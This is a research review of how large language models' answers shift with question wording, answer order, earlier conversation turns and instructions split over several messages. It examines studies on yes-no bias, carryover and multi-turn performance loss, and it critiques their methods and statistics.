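*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates such causes in ten more recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. A model that approves of an action should answer yes to "do you approve?" and no to "do you oppose?", but models often give the same answer to both. They may prefer a word, a position on the page, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang varied these independently and measured each preference on a scale from −1 to +1. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an overall bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna had an overall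 bias of only −0.08, but a preference of +0.42 for affirming, which remained after Huang balanced the letters and positions.

Swapping the answer letters, as Kang did, averages out a model's preference for a letter or for its place in the key, but not a preference for answering yes. That preference doesn't necessarily create a question-order effect, since it can raise the yes rate equally in both orders. But it can push the yes rates for both questions towards 100%, where order effects are hard to see.

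### Telling a robust answer from a saturated one

A model that gives the same answer under every condition may be insensitive to those conditions, or it may lean so far to one side at the start that their influence doesn't show. Huang distinguishes these cases by first asking the model to rate each course of action on a numerical scale, which gives its stance *θ* without a yes-or-no question. Huang then models the probability of endorsing the action as 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* ± *m*)/*s*)), where *m* is how far a change of format shifts the model and *s* is how gradually its answers pass from no to yes as its stance changes.

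For a model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, changing the format moves the probability from 2% to 98% on a dilemma where the model's stance is neutral. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.8, the probability stays above 99.9% in both formats. The model is equally susceptible to the format change in both cases, but the effect is visible only when its stance is neutral.

Three models had almost no average bias but behaved differently. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still hardly reacted to the format, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit suggests two large influences in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning switched so abruptly from no to yes (*s* = 0.03) that the data couldn't show whether it was robust.

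These tests used single questions, but the lesson also applies to question order. An experimenter should include questions on which the model is close to undecided, checking this separately for each model. Measuring shifts in log-odds also helps, because a shift from 99.9% to 99% is then a change of 2.3, about as large as a shift from 50% to 91%. Log-odds don't help with tests of the QQ equality, however, because the equality is about probabilities.

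### Question order in a longer questionnaire

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, studied question order with a 120-item personality test. They asked seven models the items separately and then in a single conversation that kept all the earlier answers. For some of the models, they also compared three orders: random, grouped by personality trait, and rotating through the traits. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo scored about the same in every order. The scores of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B varied with the order and changed most when items were grouped by trait.

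The two GPT models also had the largest score changes between answering questions separately and answering them in a single conversation. They therefore showed strong carryover with little order effect, at least in their overall scores. Each score averages many items, so individual answers may have changed in opposite directions without affecting the average.

In another test, Sandhan and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers in the transcript with the neutral option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models had originally chosen it only two or three times in 120 items. With the altered history, the two GPT models chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it every time. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models drew partly on an intrinsic personality while the other two relied only on the history. A simpler explanation is that models tend to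 continue a long run of identical letters, some less than others. The test can't distinguish these explanations because the neutral option always had the letter C.

The models in that experiment are old, but more recent work also finds carryover. *AMEL* (2026) reports that a history of mostly positive or mostly negative judgments pulled the next judgment in the same direction across 12 models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that the influence of a model's earlier answers varies with the model and even with the system prompt. Researchers who simulate respondents therefore can't assume that an order effect measured on one model will hold for another.

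### Can a model's probabilities stand for a population?

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found similar saturation in GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it personas defined by six traits, including age, education and party, and asked the same persona the same opinion question 50 times. In 57% of the persona and question combinations they tested, all 50 answers were identical.

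A person asked the same question 50 times would also mostly repeat one answer, so this repetition is not a fault in itself. The spread of answers in a survey comes largely from differences between people. But real people who share the same six traits often disagree, and a single fixed answer leaves out that disagreement. When Jang and colleagues combined the answers of 100 personas, 46% of the responses would have had to change to match the real survey.

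Training seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues asked models to draw answers at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. One of the models was OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training. Its average error rose from 0.24 in the base model, which had only learned to continue text, to 0.44 after all the stages that turned it into an assistant. More training on ordinary text did not raise the error in a different model. This supports an explanation Kang considered for saturation, although drawing random answers is a different task from giving an opinion.

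Using a base model does not fully solve the problem. *SimBench* (2025) found that base models imitate human answers better on questions where people are divided, while instruction-tuned models do better where people agree. A base model may therefore give more varied answers, but its order effects may differ from those of the assistant people use.

Another approach is to ask a model what percentage of people would choose each answer. This reduced the error of Jang and colleagues' simulation from 46% to 22%. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) likewise found that asking for a distribution came much closer to human survey results than asking for single answers. However, the improvement concerns the model's knowledge of people rather than its own behavior. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that on 37% of World Values Survey questions, the answer a model described as most common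 differed from the one it was most likely to give.

A model can also match human opinions by accident. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages given by OLMo-3.1-32B, Mongolia came second, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolian answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly. Matching averages is an even weaker test. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated an unpublished experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. Some models matched the average human response well but were further from the spread of human purchases than a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

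Question-order tests depend on how people's answers to different questions are related, which the distribution of answers to each question doesn't show. If half the population says yes to A and half says yes to B, these may be the same people or opposite halves. The share of people who answer the two questions differently is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce the way answers to different questions go together across social groups. A model with additional training on text from each group matched the answers to single questions better than a model that was only given a persona, but it matched the links between questions slightly worse, and neither model came close to the human pattern.

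Kang suggests building a population from many personas or models and asking each one the questions in both orders. The proportions must be the same in both orders, or a change in the mix of respondents will look like an effect of question order. Even then, if half the simulated respondents have a *q* of +0.3 and the other half −0.3, the population satisfies the equality although none of its members does. Kang therefore recommends reporting results for each persona or model as well as for the whole population.

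## How a model's own earlier answers affect its next ones

In an ordinary chat, the context contains both the user's questions and the model's answers, so either may affect a later answer. After a question about Clinton, a model's opinion of Gore might shift because the user brought up Clinton or because the model has just called Clinton honest, and only the second is an effect of the model's own earlier answer.

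To isolate the effect of a model's earlier answer on its next one, the experimenter has to change the earlier answer and keep everything else the same. Counting how often one answer follows another in live conversations can't isolate this effect, because two answers may occur together without either influencing the other.

### Changing a single word

Marcus Armstrong's *Written Once, Read Differently* tests how a model's earlier answer affects its next one, using 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions cover 120 entities, such as chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians. Each entity has six yes-or-no questions, which make 30 ordered pairs, for a total of 3,600. Armstrong wrote two conversations for each pair. In both, the user asks the first question, the model's turn contains a one-word answer, and the user asks the second question. That answer is "Yes" in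 one conversation and "No" in the other, and the conversations are otherwise identical, token for token.

Armstrong calls the resulting difference the coupling:

*κ* = (log-odds of a yes to the second question after "Yes") − (log-odds of a yes to the second question after "No")

Suppose a model is asked first whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. If its first answer is "Yes", the probability of "Yes" to the second question is 20%, which is a log-odds of ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If its first answer is "No", that probability is 50%, a log-odds of 0. The coupling is the difference between the two log-odds, −1.39. It is negative because a second "Yes" is less likely after a "Yes" than after a "No".

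A drop in an answer's probability from 99.9% after "No" to 99.6% after "Yes" gives the same coupling, although a user would almost never see a different answer. When asked the second question alone, the 19 instruction-tuned models gave one answer at least 99% probability in two thirds of the test pairs.

The coupling also compares the effects of the two forced answers with each other, not with the clean context, so it doesn't show which one changed the model's probabilities. If the model in the example gives "mainly a hobby" a 50% chance in a clean context, only the forced "Yes" changed that probability, but if it gives 20%, only the forced "No" did.

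When the first answer is a single word without hidden reasoning, a forced "Yes" leaves exactly the same context as a "Yes" the model produced, so the next answer has the same probabilities. Forcing such answers is therefore not a limitation in itself, although Armstrong lists it as one because answers that the model generates itself might work differently. The actual limitation is that the design includes many answers the model would rarely give. Every question serves equally often as the first and as the second, so in about two thirds of the test pairs, one of the two conversations contains a first answer that the model would give at most one time in a hundred. The coupling measures how a model would react to such an answer, which live conversations hardly ever contain. The experiment also doesn't cover longer answers, in which a model gives reasons that it may later repeat or build on.

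### Consistency is not the whole explanation

In the three base models, a yes usually made the next yes more likely, with a positive coupling in 63%, 74% and 93% of pairs. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, so a yes more often made the next yes less likely.

Some negative couplings are logical, because a model that has called a tomato a fruit should be less likely to call it a vegetable. But the sign of the couplings varied between models. The share of positive couplings ranged from 12% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to 100% in Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model of the same family. If models were only keeping their opinions consistent, the sign would follow from the meaning of the two questions, and different models would mostly agree on it.

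The sign can even change within one model. All these figures come from conversations in which the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context) told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to be a helpful assistant instead, its share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. The next largest change among the six models Armstrong tested this way was from 44% to 62%. Kang used the same Qwen model for the QQ equality, first with direct instructions and then with a survey persona, so part of the difference between Kang's two sets of results could come from this reversal.

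The right coupling depends on whether the model is answering as a survey respondent or as an assistant. Suppose that 20% of people who call chess a sport also call it mainly a hobby, compared with 50% of people who don't call it a sport. A model that imitates a random adult should then have a coupling of −1.39, because its first answer is evidence about which kind of person it is playing. A coupling of zero would mean that its answers were unrelated, unlike a real respondent's. For an assistant, zero is closer to the right target, since its earlier answer doesn't change whether chess is mainly a hobby. Even then, the first answer may settle how broadly the conversation uses a vague word like "sport". Armstrong doesn't compare the couplings with human data, so the experiment shows that earlier answers influence later ones, but not how much of that influence is an error.

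The effect on ordinary probabilities was moderate in every model except Qwen3-0.6B. Switching the first answer changed the chance of a yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in the other models and 71 points in Qwen3-0.6B. The change in Qwen3-0.6B was always in the direction of the first answer, so its behavior is well described as simple repetition.

### A shared direction inside the model

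As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Armstrong recorded this point at the first answer, once for "Yes" and once for "No", and subtracted one from the other. This gives the direction from one answer to the other. It depends only on the first question, because the second hasn't appeared yet.

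If two questions have similar directions, an answer to one tends to push the answer to the other the same way. Armstrong compared the similarity of each pair's directions with the pair's coupling, using entities that were not used to choose the layer. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85, depending on the model. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.68 after Armstrong controlled for how similar the questions were in wording and in the model's state just before answering, so similarity between the questions does not fully explain the correlation. Direction similarity predicted coupling less well for second questions the model was unsure about, where a prediction would be most useful. The average correlation was 0.53 for second questions where the model was less than 90% sure of its answer and 0.75 for those where it was nearly certain.

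Armstrong then averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction and erased it by replacing the part of the activations that lies along it with a constant, at every token and across a range of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, compared with between 75% and 106% after erasing a random direction.

The two conversations differ only in whether the first answer was yes or no, so removing every trace of that difference would have to abolish the coupling. The result is informative because removing a single direction was enough, and the same direction worked for chess and for politicians. In a few models, however, this direction also partly represents a general tendency to answer yes or no, so erasing it changes more than carryover. Even the least disruptive version of the procedure reversed 40% of the answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave to single questions with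 no history, and 34% of those from Qwen3-4B. The figure was 10% or less in 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models.

The sign of the coupling depends mostly on how the second question responds to this direction. Armstrong added a fixed step along it and recorded which way the second answer moved. In the three base models, the answer moved the opposite way on 0% to 21% of questions, towards "no" after a step towards "yes". This happened on 14% to 49% of questions in their instruction-tuned versions, and on 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Instruction tuning therefore seems to change how a model uses its earlier answers more than how it stores them, although three pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

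### Whose answer it is

Armstrong always placed the first answer in the model's own turn, so the experiment can't show whether the same word from someone else would have had the same effect. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests this by having a model answer a question twice. The model tended to stick to its first answer when it could see that answer, which is called choice-supportive bias. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which is not a significant difference.

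*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a similar result by Tsui. Fourteen open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from outside, and the average rate of this failure was 64.5%. Both findings suggest that models treat their own words differently from outside text. However, they concern whether a model revises an answer, so they don't show whether that answer affects its response to a different question.

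A history can affect a model's answer to an unrelated question even if the model wrote none of that history. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) asked models to act as a character, such as Alex, who has to decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first described something good, neutral or bad that the character had done, unrelated to the decision. These descriptions systematically changed the models' choices. They distinguish consistency, where good deeds lead to further good choices, licensing, where good deeds lead to selfish choices, and compensation, where bad deeds lead to good choices. Some of what looks like self-consistency in a chat could therefore be a more general tendency to continue a character's story. Researchers could test this directly by repeating Armstrong's conversations with the first answer attributed to another respondent.

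### Runs of yes and no verdicts

*AMEL* studies the longer histories that build up when someone uses a single conversation to grade many items. Twelve models from five providers judged whether code was ready for production, whether comments were appropriate for a forum, and whether meals were healthy. Each item appeared either in a clean context or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 scripted turns whose verdicts were 90% no, 90% yes, or evenly mixed. The main experiment produced 84,088 responses, with about ten repetitions for each combination of model, item and history.

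*AMEL* concludes that the history pulls new verdicts towards its prevailing answer, but its results suggest that the history pushes them away from it. The paper's bias score is the probability of a target answer after the history, minus the probability of that answer in the clean context. The target is "no" for the mostly-no and mixed histories and "yes" for the mostly-yes ones. A negative score after a mostly-no history therefore means the models answered "no" less often than in the clean context.

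| History | Target answer | Average score | Change in the yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly no | No | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly mixed | No | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly yes | Yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

By this equation, every kind of history made a yes more likely, and the mostly-no history had the largest effect. *AMEL* nonetheless describes the score of −0.113 as a push towards "no". Its headline figure, an average score of −0.054, has no clear direction because it combines scores with different target answers. Measured as a change in the yes rate, the same results show an average rise of about nine points.

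A misprint in the equation can't explain the contradiction, because scores in an appendix match the equation as printed. The appendix lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, rejected ten times out of ten in the clean context and approved ten times out of ten after a mostly-no history. Each has a score of −1.00, as the equation gives. If the score always measured the change in the yes rate, it would be +1.00. The appendix states that these verdicts moved away from the history, but describes them as resistance on particular items. The averages in the table show the same movement across the whole experiment.

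A follow-up on the code items measures the probability of "yes" directly instead of using the score. In the clean context, this probability was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B, and it rose for both models after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. After 50 evenly mixed turns, the two models' scores on the same items were −0.30 and −0.45. A yes rate of about 0.13 can't fall by 0.30, so these scores must describe a fall in the no rate, which means the score's equation is right but its stated direction is wrong.

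The models may have approved more code partly because the scripted verdicts were accurate and showed them which standard to apply. GPT-4.1 Nano's yes rate was only 0.13, even though a third of the code was clearly good, so it must have rejected most of the good code. A few correct verdicts could have shown it that it was being too strict. Consistent with this, its no rate fell by only 5 points after 50 turns of simple factual questions, such as the capital of France, but by 30 points after 50 mixed verdicts. For Llama 3.2 3B, the drops were 18 and 45 points.

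Contrast may explain why the yes rate rose most after a mostly-no history. The verdicts were accurate, so such a history consists mainly of bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals, and the next item may look better by comparison. The experiment can't separate this effect from the influence of the verdicts themselves, because the user's turns differ between the histories as much as the model's do. Isolating the effect of the model's own words would require keeping the items the same and changing only the verdicts, as Armstrong did with a single answer.

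Another test placed five mostly-no turns at the start, at the end or at intervals in a 50-turn conversation that was otherwise evenly mixed. The scores, averaged across GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, and *AMEL* concludes that any five such turns have the full effect wherever they are. But the two models' average score after 50 evenly mixed turns was already about −0.38, so the five mostly-no turns may have had no effect in any position.

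*AMEL* also includes a live test, in which three models judged all 21 items of a task in one conversation and saw their own previous verdicts. When the items were sorted from good to borderline to bad, the probability of a "no" verdict rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 by the time the bad items began. *AMEL* presents this as a sign of self-reinforcing bias, although its appendix notes that the sorted order confounds position with quality. Even a perfect judge would say no to the bad items at the end. Comparing each verdict with the verdict on the same item in a clean context removes this problem. By that measure, the sorted order had no significant overall effect, while a second order that interleaved good and bad items had a larger, significant effect. This counts against the paper's advice to interleave items, though shifts in opposite directions may have canceled out in the sorted order.

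The evidence that histories change verdicts does not depend on the direction of the change. After a history, a model's most common verdict on an item differed from its most common verdict in the clean context in 15.3% of cases. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because each most common verdict comes from only ten samples. We can't tell how many, because there is no second set of clean-context samples to show how often verdicts change without a history. *AMEL*'s main recommendation, to judge each item in a fresh context, is sensible whichever direction the history shifts verdicts.

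### Removing the model's replies

An experimenter can also test how a model's earlier replies affect its next answer by deleting or replacing them. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, used 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds each. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. One version replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, another replaced it with the placeholder "[Response provided]", and a third deleted everything except the current message. GPT-5 compared each resulting answer with the one based on the full history.

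For three of the four models, answers were at least as good when summaries replaced the model's full earlier replies. Placeholders achieved this for only one model, and deleting the whole history was clearly worse for all four. The full replies mattered so little partly because 36% of the users' later messages were self-contained requests. Some other messages can't be answered without the earlier reply, such as a user's complaint that "the second one is not working" after the model has supplied a list of references.

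These comparisons measure whether the replies were useful, not whether they influenced later answers. Two answers can be equally good and still recommend different things. The placeholder version also added an instruction to focus only on the user's most recent message, so the replies were not the only thing that changed.

In the main experiment, the assistant replies came from the original logs, mostly written by GPT-4 models or other leading systems of their time. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with replies that each tested model had written itself. Two of the smaller models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, did better with the full history than with placeholders when the replies came from the logs, but worse when the replies were their own. Models may rely too heavily on their own words, but a simpler explanation is that small models write worse replies than the assistants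 in the logs. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving a model its own replies and logged replies of equal quality.

A model's earlier reply can make its next one worse. In one case, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and later told the model to use t-SNE instead. The model carried over a distance setting from its earlier code that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote a correct program when that code was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 search for such cases in 729 of GPT-5.2's answers, and it flagged 14% of them. The most common type was an answer that followed an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

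To test whether long context alone caused the carryover, Huang and colleagues took the 96 answers with the three most common types and regenerated them after replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. None of the new answers had the problem. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a false claim from an earlier reply is unlikely to reappear once that reply is removed. They also reran only flagged answers, some of which might have had no errors when rerun with the original history. A better control would rerun the flagged answers with the history unchanged and count how many errors returned.

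Math problems can be scored without relying on a judge's opinion. Huang and colleagues used 103 school word problems whose details the user reveals over several turns, a format in which models often commit to an answer too early. Replacing the model's earlier attempts with placeholders restored only part of the lost accuracy, so the results don't show that the model's own replies account for the whole loss. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and relied on it later.

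A model might also review its own work better in a fresh context. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session, where the work was produced, scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse. A second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7%. The first version of Song's paper also reported a clear advantage for the fresh review over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records. The clearest loss therefore came with a second review in the same session, though that comparison is imperfect because the two sets of reviews were in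 different languages.

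## The same information given in a different order

A model should answer equally well whether a user states a whole task in one message or supplies the same details over five, provided the details don't conflict. Experimenters test this by giving the model the same details in every conversation and changing when each one arrives.

### Splitting one instruction into several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces. One is a math problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user says who his opponent is, then gives his building rate, the target and the melting rate.

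A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing one that fits the conversation and rewording it lightly. The conversation history contains the tested model's own replies, not prewritten ones. Laban and colleagues tested fifteen models on six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, school math, table captions and document summaries. With ten runs of each instruction in each format, this produced more than 200,000 conversations.

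Average performance was 39% lower in relative terms when the instruction was spread over several turns than when it was given in one message. The drop varied widely by task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries, but only from 91.7 to 70.7 on math.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which could lose information. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Models then reached 95.1% of their score with the original wording, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss.

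The scoring favors the split version. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 version of their paper that the simulation scores every attempt at an answer and counts the best one, so a five-piece conversation gives the model up to five tries. But the simulated user is not very helpful. It reveals at most one piece at a time, even if the model asks for everything it needs, whereas many real users would answer two questions at once. The prompt for a similar simulated user in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) describes the user as "inherently lazy".

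Laban and colleagues attribute most of the drop to unreliability rather than lost ability. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. But four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong, and on those tasks, these definitions count almost any moderate drop as unreliability. With the usual percentile interpolation, a model that solves an instruction nine times out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 10. If it solves the instruction only five times out of ten, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. The result shows that models could still solve most of the split instructions some of the time, but not that randomness caused the failures.

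Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to make GPT-4o less reliable. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with a single message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. These instructions were more complex than the study's average, so splitting a simpler instruction in two may have a smaller effect.

The best evidence for path dependence comes from a smaller test on four of the tasks, in which the user ended the conversation by restating every piece in one message. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the bulleted list in a clean context, 59.1 in the split conversation, and 76.6 after the final restatement. For GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 84.4, 50.4 and 66.5. The restatement contained everything in the bulleted list, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points comes from the earlier conversation. The user also told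 the model that its previous solutions were wrong, which was true and should have helped. When a conversation has gone wrong, pasting all the requirements into a new chat therefore works better than repeating them in the old one.

Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose full solutions before they have the details, fill the gaps with guesses, and then rely on these early attempts. A warning in the system prompt that the user might gradually reveal the task improved scores by only about 1%.

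### Newer models and users who change their minds

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%. The drop shrank most on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulates users who also change details and switch between related tasks. Each conversation has up to seven turns and ends with the user wanting exactly what the original benchmark question asked for, so the original answer key still applies. GPT 5.5's score fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on math, from 80% to 71% on database queries, and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. GPT 5.1's score on software repairs fell from 72% to zero, largely because it used up its allowance of tool calls, so that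 score is poor evidence about whether it followed the user's changes.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much performance drops when a task is split and when it is changed. The study used 414 of Laban's tasks and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and scored only the final response. In some conversations, the user proposed a change to one detail, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accepted or rejected it. In others, the user only asked for clarification of that detail.

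| What the user does | Accuracy in one message | Accuracy over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Also asks for clarification of one detail | not tested | 51.0% |
| Also proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Also proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

A rejected proposal doesn't change the task, but accuracy over several turns was 8 points lower with one than without. Two messages of harmless clarification lowered accuracy by about 4 points, so roughly half of the loss comes from the extra discussion. The rejected proposal also lowered accuracy in a single message, where the model hadn't written any earlier replies, so commitment to an early answer can't fully explain the loss.

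Chen and colleagues found the rejected detail in 60% of the wrong answers to tasks that a model had solved without the proposal but failed with it. When the user accepted the change, the replaced detail appeared in 31% of such errors. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to chance, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time even if nothing changes.

The size of the loss from splitting is less certain than the table suggests. On database queries, five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% over several turns, although they include both a small open model and Claude Sonnet 5. This narrow range hints at a shared obstacle in the test, such as the simulated user's wording or the expected form of the answer. Gemma 4, one of the five, reached 64% after training on similar conversations, so a model can learn to overcome the obstacle. On Python tasks, GPT-5.6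 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%.

### Clarifying before or after the first attempt

None of these experiments simply swaps two messages, but one by Lin and colleagues, whose example of the memo for "tomorrow's review" appeared earlier, comes closer. They wrote 290 writing, planning and coding tasks in which a later message clarifies an ambiguous first request. They then compared a full version, a version that gives the clarification first, and one that starts with the ambiguous request. All three versions contain equivalent information by the end.

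| Version | Gemini-2.5-Pro success | Gemini-2.5-Flash success |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarified-first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous-first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

The order effect is the difference between the last two rows, about 7 points for Pro and 10 for Flash. Pro satisfied 74% of the explicit constraints in every version, even as its answers became less likely to meet the request as a whole.

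Lin and colleagues explain the order effect by "old-hypothesis contamination", meaning that parts of the answer still follow the interpretation that the user has ruled out. Formally, let *φ*(*y*, *z*) be how strongly an answer *y* supports an interpretation *z*. With *z*⁻ as the outdated interpretation and *z*⁺ as the clarified one, the contamination score is

*C* = max(0, *φ*(*y*, *z*⁻) − *φ*(*y*, *z*⁺))

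Suppose the finished memo in the example has a support score of 0.7 for the engineering postmortem interpretation and 0.4 for the board meeting one. This formula gives it a score of zero, although it still reads partly like a board paper. Lin and colleagues also allow a broader measure that counts any trace of the old interpretation in the wording, meaning or structure. In the experiments, Gemini-2.5-Pro was the judge, and average scores ranged from 0 to 1.2.

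In the ambiguous-first version, contamination averaged 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding, and success rates were 69.3%, 37.5% and 24.4%, respectively. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption is easy to edit out of a text but hard to remove from a program, where it can determine the data format, the function's inputs and the order of operations. This is plausible, but the coding tasks may also be harder. Separating these explanations requires comparing the clarified-first and ambiguous-first versions within each type of task.

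Whether a model acknowledges a correction is a poor measure of whether the correction worked. In coding tasks, models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of answers and revised their work in 86.4%, so between 7.1% and 13.6% of answers contained an acknowledgment but no real revision. In writing tasks, models acknowledged the correction in 84.0% of answers and revised their work in 94.3%, so they sometimes revised without acknowledging it.

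Compared with the raw history, a summary of the conversation raised success from 43.2% to 48.7% but raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. Lin and colleagues found that 62.5% of summaries presented an unresolved question as settled, though only 5% adopted the wrong interpretation. A ledger that recorded one current interpretation raised contamination further, to 0.295, with success at 44.6%. Since summaries raised both success and contamination, a contamination score is not a substitute for measuring the quality of the answer.

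Prompting the model to track several interpretations produced a much higher contamination score of 1.03, possibly because the answers openly mentioned the alternatives and the judge counted those mentions as traces.

Lin and colleagues tested whether outdated assumptions cause the problem by telling the model, after the clarification, to discard its assumptions and rebuild the answer. Contamination fell from 0.100 to 0, and success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. The percentages fit 40 conversations per condition, which would mean 11 successes instead of 7. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the judge gave whole-number scores, all of the reduction in contamination could come from four answers or fewer. The instruction to rebuild also drew attention to the clarified requirement, so the improvement might not depend on discarding assumptions.

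The main experiment is also limited because both models belong to the same family and one of them judged the answers, including its own. Lin and colleagues say that they can't rule out recency, the tendency to give the latest text more weight. Recency should help the ambiguous-first version because the clarification comes last, but it may make the model neglect parts of the original request, which is further back. This could lower success even if the model never committed to the wrong interpretation.

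*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevented early attempts by giving coding agents the whole history of a request before they started work. For each of five software tasks, all the histories led to the same final requirements. One stated them directly, and others repeated them, split them up, replaced an old rule or canceled a temporary one. Across 14 combinations of models and agent software, the success rate was 78.8% for the direct request and averaged 78.7% for the other four histories. These similar success rates fit the view that premature work causes much of the drop in performance in ordinary conversations, though five tasks are too few to establish this.

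Wu and colleagues also emphasize that, of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct request, 35 failed with at least one of the other histories. Chance could produce a similar figure, because each case had four further chances to fail. If every run had an independent 10% chance of failure, whatever the history, 34% of cases would include at least one failure in those four runs. The fair comparison is with an agent that receives the direct request four more times.

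### How an outdated detail keeps its influence

When a user corrects an earlier detail, the original stays in the transcript. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied how this affects the activations of eight open models, using conversations in which a user looks for things like restaurants and sometimes changes a detail. They trained simple classifiers to read these details from the activations.

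After a user replaced one value with another, classifiers could still identify both values where the user had mentioned them. Choosing between the two, they were right 87% to 90% of the time for the old value and 89% to 94% for the new one, where guessing would give 50%. Just before the model acted, however, a classifier identified which value was current only 48% to 58% of the time, close to chance.

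Most chat models are causal transformers, in which the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a user writes "Tuesday" and later "sorry, Thursday", the correction can't change the activations at "Tuesday", so the old value stays readable. The model therefore has to work out which day applies when it processes the later text.

A readable value may still have no effect on the answer, so Dokme and Heck tested for an effect by blocking later tokens from drawing on the mention of the value. They built 214 pairs of conversations in which the same value appears in the same place, and only the user's closing message determines whether it is still current. They measured the log-probability of that value minus that of its rival. Blocking the mention lowered this difference by an average of 14.66 units when the value was current and by 6.31 when the user had replaced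 it. Blocking random text of the same length had almost no effect.

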